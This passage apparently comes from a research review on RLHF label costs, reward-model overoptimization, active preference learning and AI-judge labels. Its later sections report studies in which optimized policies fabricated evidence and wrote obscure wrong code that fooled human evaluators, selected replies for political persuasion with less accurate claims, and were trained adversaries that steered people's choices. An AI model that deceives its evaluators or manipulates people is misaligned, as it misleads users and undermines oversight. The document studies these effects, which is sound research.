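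In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation for the advantage of on-policy labels. They analyze a version of DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, and measure error as the distance from the best policy. Each large enough batch of labels moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter and its labels are more informative.

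A developer who samples only from the reference policy needs, in the worst case, on the order of C/ε² labels to reduce the error to ε. The coverage number C is large when the reference policy poorly covers the best policy's responses. With on-policy batches, the developer needs on the order of C × log(1/ε) labels. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first requirement by 100 and the second by 2. The result assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that their preferences depend in a simple way on known features, so real savings could be much smaller.

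### The gain from k rounds

The reinforcement learning curve from the 2022 simulation gives a rough estimate of how much relabelling is worth. In that curve, the gold reward is d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who divides the distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and adds

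(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total over k rounds is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is β × d × log k more than the policy would gain by covering the same distance in a single round.

One of the derivation's two assumptions is that distances add up across rounds. The simulation supports this, because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The assumption would fail if a later round reversed some of the changes from an earlier one.

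The other assumption is that α and β are the same in every round, which requires each new reward model to be as reliable around the current policy as the first was around the reference policy. The formula doesn't give the number of labels this takes. A developer who split a fixed label budget among k rounds might get a worse α and β in each.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4. With a single reward model, the gold reward peaks at 1.8, at a distance of about 4.5 (20 nats). If the developer covers the same distance in four rounds, the formula gives 4.3. Eight rounds give 5.5, because each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.25.

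Relabelling also lets the policy move further before the gold reward peaks. The total reward is k times the reward from a round of length d/k, so it is highest when every round stops at its own peak. In the example, four rounds move the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 18, where the gold reward is 7.2. Distance grows in proportion to training steps, so the policy can usefully train for four times as many steps.

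The formula's peak grows in proportion to the number of rounds, k, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and they expect their curve to break down over very short distances. The formula also conflicts with the ceiling derived by Aouad and colleagues when k is large, because with M new labels in each round, that ceiling grows only as the square root of log(kM).

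Relabelling does not change regressional error, because independent noise affects α, while k appears only in the term with β. If the proxy reward rises by 1.5 for each unit of distance and α is 1, a third of the early gain in proxy reward is noise, in the tenth round as in the first. Fresh labels reduce only the later decline, which the researchers attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

### Four rounds of relabelling in simulation

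Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds with a simulated judge, a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their proxies had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. The researchers repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

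The most reliable configuration kept all earlier labels and restarted the policy from the reference policy in every round. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the proxy's scores came closer to the gold model's. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, falling below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

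The number of labels also grew in each round, so the researchers compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data: keeping all the comparisons, using only the newest 1,000, and drawing a sample of constant size from all rounds. Keeping everything worked best, which shows that the number of labels still matters. But both constant-size methods did much better than the first round with no more labels, so the difference must come from which responses the labels covered. The experiment didn't include a run with 4,000 labels drawn entirely from the reference policy, so it doesn't show how much of the best method's advantage came from when the labels were collected.

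Restarting every round wastes computing power because the policy has to cover the same distance again, but it needs no extra labels. Continuing from the latest policy instead often failed. Policies that overoptimized early did not recover when they received a better reward model. In the runs that always continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A compromise, which began each round partway between the previous starting point and the policy trained from it, improved steadily on average but did not fix the worst runs.

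Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the policy's responses becoming less varied. Reinforcement learning can only make a response more likely after the policy has written it. If 99.9% of responses share a flaw, a batch of 256 has less than a one-in-four chance of including any response without that flaw, so even an accurate reward model has almost nothing good to reward.

The k-round formula suggests another reason. Total reward is k times the reward from one round, so if each round runs long enough to end below its starting reward, adding rounds multiplies the loss. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy therefore has to stop each round before that happens.

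### Training until the expert's scores fall

Ye and Benton (2026) built such a stopping rule into the training loop in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained the policy against a proxy until an expert's scores began to fall, then collected new feedback from the expert, updated the proxy and resumed training. The expert was a language model standing in for a human whose time is scarce. It wrote a detailed critique of each response and gave the response a score out of 100.

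They tried this in two settings. In the first, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both settings, the proxy was based on the same model as the policy.

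To find out how much improvement was possible, they trained directly on the expert's scores for on the order of 100,000 responses. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method recovered, and how many times fewer expert samples it needed than direct training did.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
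|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback added to the proxy's prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on small batches of feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on large batches of feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The in-context methods, which put the expert's feedback into the proxy's prompt, needed few samples but recovered only about a third of the improvement. For the research plans, they did no better than the proxy without feedback. They also used most of their expert samples for purposes other than teaching the proxy. In the story setting, each scoring guide used only 10 of the expert's critiques, but choosing among 20 candidate guides took 800 scored stories, and each check for overoptimization took another 100.

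Fine-tuning, which adjusts the proxy's parameters, worked much better. The fine-tuned proxies withstood optimization well enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall. The written critiques were important. A proxy trained on the scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning runs, was overoptimized within 200 steps in every round.

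The researchers also restarted the policy for each round's proxy and trained it against that proxy, which they held fixed. The proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the starting policy, but the later ones agreed better after several hundred steps. Policies trained against the second and third proxies recovered the full improvement, but a policy trained against the first proxy, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, did not. The later proxies had also learned from more samples, so the timing of those samples may not explain the whole difference.

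These savings may not carry over to human experts, whose preferences are less uniform than a single model's. The study also covers just two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

### Labels as a stopping signal

A single check for a fall in average approval takes few labels, but the number needed for regular checks grows in proportion to the length of the run. In the story setting, each training step used 64 responses, and the in-context method checked 100 responses every 50 steps, or about one for every 32 used in training. A developer who checks regularly therefore doesn't get the full benefit of amortization, but still needs far fewer labels than if a judge scored every response.

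Warning signs that need fewer new labels are less reliable. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to each half of their comparisons, then trained the policy against one model and used the other to check it. The two scores agreed at first and later diverged, which revealed overoptimization without any new labels. But the researchers cautioned that both models might share mistakes, in which case the scores would rise together. Ye and Benton tried to predict the expert's scores from the correlation between expert and proxy. Measuring that correlation cleanly took about 1,000 samples, and the expert's scores sometimes fell while it was still positive.

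The price of labels can affect the amount of optimization through the stopping rule. Suppose approval peaks after 500 steps against any one reward model, and a useful update takes 1,500 labels. At $10 a label, a developer with $30,000 for updates can afford two, for a total of 1,500 steps. At $1 a label, the same money pays for 20 updates and a total of 10,500 steps. The results of Wolf and colleagues suggest that the later rounds might add little, but even one or two extra rounds would allow more useful optimization than a single reward model can support.

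The labels do not cause the extra steps, since the developer could run all 10,500 steps against the first reward model, even as approval fell. The argument from costly feedback is therefore partly right about developers who stop training when overoptimization begins, because expensive labels give them a reason to stop sooner, while cheap fresh labels let them usefully train for longer.

Relabelling does not correct judge error, however. A response that fools the judges wins its comparisons, and the next reward model scores it higher.

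## Choosing labels well and replacing human labels with model labels

Developers can spend less on labels in two ways. They can use active preference learning, which means choosing more carefully which pairs the human judges see, so that each human label is more informative. They can also have a language model judge the pairs, which cuts the price of a label from more than a dollar to a cent or two.

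### Which pairs are worth a label

A label adds little information if the reward model could already predict it. Selection by uncertainty therefore means asking judges to label the pairs for which the model's prediction is closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% may mean either that the model has learned that judges split evenly on such pairs, in which case another label adds almost nothing, or that it has learned nothing about them. To tell these cases apart, developers can train several scoring networks on the same labels and look for pairs on which their predictions differ. If half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, one label is strong evidence against one of the halves.

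Choosing labels by uncertainty alone can still waste them. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that predicting a winner requires only the sign of the score gap. Suppose the labels so far place one gap between 1 and 5 and another between −0.5 and 0.7. The first range is more than three times as wide, but all of it is positive, so the winner is already clear and the next label should go to the other pair. Their method weighs the uncertainty of each gap against its size, and it learned from fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

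However, the winner of a near-tie may matter little to the policy, since judges approve of both responses about equally. Another approach is to select pairs by their relevance to policy improvement. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show why this is needed using an example with three possible responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An existing method encourages the policy to generate responses whose value relative to the good one is still uncertain, so the policy generates the two bad ones. Because the method draws both responses in each pair from that policy, judges keep comparing the bad responses with each other, and the uncertainty about their value relative to the good one never shrinks.

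Li and Yan prove that this policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the best achievable value (average score minus the KL penalty) for many comparisons. If scores run from 0 to 1, this lasts for about 11,000 comparisons when the penalty weight λ is 0.1 and more than 240 million when λ is 0.05.

Comparing every new response with one from a fixed reference policy doesn't help if the reference policy is poor. Suppose it nearly always writes a response worth 0, while two better responses are worth 8 and 6. In the Bradley-Terry model, they would beat the poor response 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, so a developer would need thousands of labels to tell which is better. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

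Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and favour responses whose advantage over that previous policy is uncertain. This directs labels to differences that could improve the policy. With λ at 0.1, they prove that the average shortfall per comparison shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes a fixed list of possible responses and no prompts, a far simpler setting than a language model's.

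### A tenfold saving in simulation

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open language model. They simulated the human judge with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, the simulator calculated a Bradley-Terry probability and used it to choose one at random.

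The baseline was offline training, which collects all its labels on the starting policy's responses. The active method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The simulator judged the pair on which 100 small scoring networks disagreed most. These networks shared the main body of the reward model and added less than 5% to its size. On a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

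The active method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000, as measured by win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. Frequent updating with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the reduction in labels.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels under their method would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They had 200,000 training prompts and collected one choice per prompt, so the projection goes 5 times beyond the data for the active method and 5,000 times beyond it for the baseline. They fitted the curve

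win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. Under these curves, the equivalent number of offline labels grows as a power of the number of active labels. To get from 200,000 equivalent labels at 20,000 to a billion at a million, the power must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. Even a true 1,000-fold gain in labels might bring only a modest gain in approval, because under the log M ceiling a billion labels support only about 22% more than a million.

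### Whether saving labels raised the optimization

The table lists the work behind each batch of 64 labels, counted from the description of the algorithms. An ordered pair is one response whose probability the update changes, together with the response it is compared with. The last two columns scale these counts up to the label totals at which the methods performed equally well.

| | Offline, per 64 labels | Active, per 64 labels | Offline, 200,000 labels | Active, 20,000 labels |
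|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled | 256 | 2,048 | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Ordered pairs used to train the policy | 128 | 512 | 400,000 | 160,000 |
| Policy updates | 1 | 2 | 3,125 | 625 |

The active method did more optimization per label, with twice as many updates and four times as many pairs. But it reached the same win rate with a fifth of the total updates and fewer than half the total pairs, so by these measures, saving labels also reduced total optimization.

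The update counts are only a rough guide to optimization pressure. The offline method kept whichever saved version of the policy scored best, so its final policy may have had fewer than 3,125 updates. The active updates were also stronger in one respect, because at least half of their pairs contrasted high-scoring and low-scoring responses from a set of 16, while the offline updates used random pairs. KL divergence might have allowed a clearer comparison, but Asghari and colleagues report win rates instead. Their penalty also kept the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions rather than to the starting policy, so it limited how quickly the policy changed more than how far it moved from the start.

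The researchers made two updates per batch, but the same labels would have allowed one or twenty. One of their changes was meant to make longer training possible, because earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The usual training signal for a response is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. The researchers added a small positive constant to every signal, which prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate and gave better results than lowering the rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy.

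The reward model was essential to reducing the number of labels needed. When the researchers updated the policy directly from the judges' choices, without a reward model, the best variant did somewhat better than offline training but fell well short of the version with a reward model. This is probably because a reward model can score responses that no judge has compared. In each batch, the policy trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the labelled prompts, and then on responses to 64 further prompts with no new labels.

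The same simulator supplied the labels and measured success, so the experiment can't separate real improvements in quality from gains due to the simulator's errors. If the simulator overrates a confident tone, a method that learns the simulator's preferences from fewer labels will also learn that preference sooner, and its win rate will rise. The researchers give an example of real improvement. When asked how far a person had walked, the offline policy answered 33.33 km, while the active policy gave the correct answer of 50 km. But one example can't show how much of the higher win rate came from better answers.

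### Experiments in which random pairs did as well

Active selection does not always reduce the number of labels needed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested it on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as the policy trains. Automated judges supplied the labels. Active selection gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs, and it made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that responses from the current policy are already so informative that careful selection adds little.

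Their selection rule may also explain the result. It picked the prompts where the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied scores. The policy can often already predict the winner of these pairs, whereas Zhao and Jun would favour pairs where it can't. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule. But Ye and Benton also found that choosing samples by the variance of the proxy's scores, or by its disagreement with the expert, did not make the proxy agree better with the expert.

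Active selection did help in one case where training was fragile. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness against a weak judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 12 percentage points, mostly because some runs collapsed, while active selection lowered it by only 0.4 points. Some other policies trained against the weak judge also lost more than 10 points of general accuracy while achieving win rates above 90% with that judge.

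### Labels from language models

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human judge. It reads a prompt and two responses, often with written principles to apply, and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI system does. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some developers have the policy judge its own responses.

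Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared what the same money buys from people and from models. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on the reported cost of an earlier crowdsourcing project. Their synthetic pairs cost about 1 cent each for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. A small language model wrote the prompts and both responses, and a larger one judged each pair 32 times, with the order of the responses shuffled. A single judgment on helpfulness cost about 0.03 cents.

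They used the data to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stopped helping. Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget reached $1,000. The best human data needed a $13,000 budget to become competitive on helpfulness, where it overtook synthetic data for two of the three models. Human data never caught up on summarization, where Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

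This comparison mixes label quality with the amount of training. The researchers used DPO, with two passes through the data in batches of 16. With $1,000, they could buy 769 human pairs, enough for about 96 steps, or about 98,000 synthetic pairs, enough for about 12,000 steps. Cheaper labels led to more optimization here only because the researchers fixed the number of passes.

The human and synthetic data sets also contained different prompts and responses, and another language model judged which policies did better. On 50 comparisons per task, its judgments matched those of two of the researchers about as often as the two researchers' judgments matched each other. The sample is small, and the model that supplied the synthetic labels may share biases with the judge model that people don't have.

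*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared active selection with model labels on a different task, training classifiers to detect hate speech. The 530 human labels gathered with active selection cost $44, while 25,000 labels from a language model cost $29. Three of the four classifiers were more accurate when trained on the model labels. The active selection rules did about as well as random choice with both human and model labels. This task has no policy to optimize, so the results give no evidence about overoptimization.

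### Whose errors the labels carry

A developer who uses a model judge can train the policy for as long as before without collecting new human labels. The information about human approval then comes from the judge's pretraining text, and may also come from human feedback used in the judge's training and from the principles in its instructions. Training on model labels can therefore reuse old human labels. Asghari and colleagues' simulator, for example, learned from real people's choices before it produced any of its own.

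Model labels also pass on the model judge's errors. Let A be the difference between the model judge's preferences and human approval. Even with unlimited model labels, a reward model can only learn to predict the model judge, so its error relative to people still contains A. In the earlier normal model, approval has a variance of 1 and the developer keeps the best of 1,000 responses. Suppose a few human labels give a reward-model error with a variance of 4, while a huge number of model labels leaves only A, with a variance of 0.5. The gain in approval is 1.45 with the human labels and 2.65 with the model labels. More model labels cannot increase the gain beyond 2.65, but human labels can once they bring the variance of the error below 0.5. This could explain the pattern that Banerjee and colleagues found on helpfulness, where model labels led early and levelled off, though limited variety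 in the synthetic conversations could also explain it.

Model judges have known biases, such as favoring long responses and responses from their own model family. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared language models' predictions of what would engage readers with real engagement on online platforms. The models' preferences were consistent with one another but didn't necessarily match what readers responded to, and the models may have given too much weight to explicitly logical presentation. Simulated audiences, which replace listeners as well as judges, have the same problem.

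Human labels are not automatically better than model labels. In one of the human data sets that Banerjee and colleagues tested, preferences are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, which reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. Training on it made all three models perform worse than they had before training.

A developer can measure A by asking people to judge some of the same pairs, and then correct for it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) builds such a correction into DPO. But active selection can undo a correction that works only on average. Suppose a model judge overstates people's preference for the more detailed response by 10 percentage points on technical questions and understates it by 10 points on everyday ones. The errors cancel if half the pairs are of each kind, but if active selection picks 80% technical questions, the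 judge overstates the preference by 6 points on average.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem and proposes a rule for choosing pairs. The rule gives less weight to pairs on which a change in human preferences would look much like a change in the judge's bias, and more weight to differences that would alter the policy. It still needs some trusted human labels to separate human preferences from the judge's bias. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 model judges, the rule lowered an estimate of the policy's shortfall by 29% compared with a similar rule that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. It also better predicted people's choices on pairs held back from training.

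Few of these experiments had people judge the final policy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a small human evaluation of policies trained on labels from a simple classifier, which takes a language model's internal activations as input. With one training method, people preferred the resulting policy 76% of the time over one trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, which was more sensitive to wrong labels, the policy trained on the original labels did better.

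### Reward models trained on web text

A reward model can also learn without any judge. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, split passages of mathematical web text in two. For each opening, they treated the real continuation as the preferred response and the continuations of other passages as rejected ones, then fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. A batch of 32 passages yields 992 comparisons. Training used 11 million tokens of text.

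The method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by up to 7.7 percentage points on average and 16.1 points on mathematics. To test the scores under optimization, the researchers used their strongest reward model to train policies on mathematics problems. A policy with 3 billion parameters improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on the MATH benchmark. The same policy reached 41.9% and 43.9% when trained with two reward models that had learned from 26 million curated preference pairs.

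However, less than half of that improvement, only about 2 points, came from learning from the web text. As a control, the researchers trained a policy against the same reward model before its training, when its scoring layer was still random, and that policy reached 39.9%. "No human annotation" describes only the new stage of training, because the underlying language model had already gone through instruction training, which may have involved human feedback.

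Web text is direct evidence of what people write but only indirect evidence of what they approve of. A real continuation usually fits its opening, so the reward model can learn to recognize coherence and perhaps correct reasoning. It has much less chance to learn whether a reader would find an answer rude or too long. The mathematics tests checked answers against known solutions, so they measured quality but not approval. This kind of reward model may avoid some errors of human judges, but it can also learn the mistakes and habits of the people who wrote the text.

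Strong selection can still exploit a reward model trained without preference labels, much as it can exploit one trained with too few. Fan and colleagues normally added a penalty that kept scores close to zero. Without the penalty, best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics peaked at a small n and then fell, eventually below the accuracy of picking responses at random.

Learning from text can also make later labels more useful. When the researchers trained a reward model on an ordinary preference data set, its RewardBench 2 accuracy rose by 6.5 points if it started as a plain language model and by 10.4 points if it had first learned from the web text. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes another method, which computes the reward from the probabilities that a second language model assigns to each token, without training a reward model.

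### Three uses of a saving

How cheaper labels affect people depends on what the developer does with the savings. Suppose a developer normally buys 20,000 human labels for $26,000, and better selection makes each label as useful as ten ordinary ones.

The developer could get the same result for less money by buying 2,000 labels for $2,600. The reward model would be about as accurate as before, and the same training run would produce about the same approval. Neither the amount of optimization nor its effect on human judges would change. (The saving might be smaller in practice, since the tenfold figure comes from a larger number of labels.)

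If the developer instead keeps buying 20,000 labels, the same money pays for a more accurate reward model. In the normal model, suppose the variance of the reward-model error falls from 1 to 0.1. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses then raises approval by 3.09 instead of 2.29, about 35% more. The gains in quality and in judge error also grow by about 35%, with no extra optimization.

The developer could also use the saved labels for more rounds of relabelling, spreading 20,000 well-chosen labels over ten rounds, each with a reward model about as accurate as the original one. Training could then usefully continue for longer, so in this case the saving can increase the amount of optimization. However, the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest that ten rounds might not be much better than three or four.

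Extra rounds are almost free with model labels, which cost $10 to $20 per 1,000 at the prices above. But each round corrects the reward model only towards the model judge's ratings. If that judge rates lists higher than people do, its new labels will reward lists again, and the policy can keep moving towards responses that the judge rates highly and people don't. A stopping rule based on the same judge's scores would not detect this, but a sample of 1,000 human comparisons would, at a cost of about $1,300.

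## Whether optimization against a model of people affects real people

Most of the experiments described so far used a simulated judge. They show that a policy can exploit a reward model, but not whether its responses then affect people more. To find out, researchers have to optimize against a model of people and then show the optimized responses to people who had no part in building it. Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries and Bai and colleagues for conversations, but both measured only which responses people preferred. A few other studies have measured whether people accept wrong answers, change their opinions or make different choices.

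### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could measure approval and quality separately. In the reading task, a policy answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. A panel of three to five people with no time limit had already determined which answer was correct. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

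The researchers trained policies with 7 billion parameters against three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments, made by people who were told to do their best and had no time limit. Another was trained on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, who had asked their own questions. For programming, the researchers had too few human evaluations to fit a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human evaluators, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

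The human evaluation took 150 hours. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever argument they read. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the original policy or the optimized one.

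| | Reading, 8,525 judgments | Reading, 38,716 comparisons | Programming, two-test rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On the questions that both policies got wrong (last row), evaluators found the optimized policy's wrong answers harder to reject. In the first column, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

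On the reading task, both policies invented evidence for wrong answers, but the original policy's inventions were sometimes nonsense, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After optimization, the arguments were consistent and used plausible statistics as support. In programming, the optimized policy wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators could no longer find the mistake by reading, so they relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

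The programming result bears on the argument from costly feedback because the reward contained no preference labels. Its only information about human judges was an observation from a pilot study that people check programs with a few easy tests. That was enough for the policy to learn to write wrong programs that passed tests not used in its training. A small label budget therefore doesn't protect people if their weakness is common and simple to describe.

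One reward model had over four times as many labels as the other, but the two sets of labels also came from different people, who answered different questions in a different format. The two reading columns therefore don't show the effect of label count.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

Perhaps any reinforcement learning on these tasks would have made wrong answers more convincing. To test this, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the oracle reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. People then evaluated these policies' answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

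Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people accepted increased much less than under the other rewards, so the extra deception came mainly from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The two rewards are harder to compare in the reading task than in programming. The oracle reward did not depend on the argument, so training did nothing to make arguments better or worse. Many evaluators found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. A reward from well-informed human judges who read and checked the argument might have produced a different result. In programming, both rewards counted passed tests and differed only in whether they used two tests or the full set. With the full set, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether the program worked.

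The study compared policies before and after training, so it doesn't show how deception grew with KL divergence or the number of training steps. It also set time limits, and people with an hour for each passage would probably have caught more of the invented evidence, although many real users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

A reward model can learn from changes of opinion instead of approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade UK adults on 707 political positions, in three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average. They measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion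 between participants who had such a conversation and a control group who did not.

To build the reward model, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far the participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. In later conversations, the system drafted 12 replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment) and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-n applied separately to each reply. The best-of-n formula gives at most 1.6 nats per reply for 12 candidates and 2.0 for 20, or about 11 and 14 nats over seven replies.

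The table shows how much this selection added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Models | Experiment | Candidates per turn | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters | Second | 12 | +2.32 (p < 0.001) |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Second | 12 | −0.08 (p = 0.86) |
| GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | Third | 20 | +0.80 (p < 0.001) |

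Hackenburg and colleagues report in the accepted version of their paper that the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points without selection, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. Selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger system. In the abstract published in *Science*, they put the largest boost from any post-training method at 51%.

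The reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o, yet it helped the Llama models most. Its predictions therefore held for new people and for replies from a different family of models.

The second row shows no significant effect for the commercial models, but the estimate is imprecise. An estimate of −0.08 with a p-value of 0.86 implies a standard error of about 0.5, so the true effect could plausibly be between about −1.0 and +0.8. That range excludes a gain as large as the Llama models' and barely includes the gain in the third experiment. Averaged over both experiments, selection added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The larger number of candidates can explain only a little of the difference between the two rows. If the replies' effects are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12.

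Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gain less because their developers have already trained them to respond consistently, so the reward model selects from similar replies. They also assigned each conversation one strategy, such as telling stories or citing facts, and selected only among replies that followed it. They expect selecting across strategies to work better, so they regard their gains as a lower bound.

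Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A successful conversation contains many sentences that had nothing to do with its success, and a model trained to imitate it copies those too. A reward model can learn which replies tend to come before a change of opinion by comparing successful conversations with unsuccessful ones.

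Selection lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points and raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. Across the assigned strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of additional persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would add only 0.35 points, so the reward model was probably selecting for other features as well. False claims seem to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

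These labels were affordable: at nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours, which would cost roughly $170,000 at $20 an hour. For the smaller models, the reward model was a good enough automatic substitute for a listener, which some people had doubted anyone could build. This was shown only for opinions reported immediately after a conversation. A follow-up to the first experiment found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, but it didn't cover replies chosen by the reward model.

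### Adversaries trained against models of human choice

In simpler tasks, researchers have trained a system against a model of people for as long as they liked and then tested it on real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan fitted neural networks to choices that people had made in simple games. They then used reinforcement learning to train adversaries against these simulated people, and finally had the adversaries play against real people.

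In the first game, the player repeatedly chose one of two squares, and some choices paid a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make the player favour one square, but had to assign the same number of rewards to each over the whole game. Real players nevertheless chose the target square about 70% of the time. The adversary did this by putting rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them.

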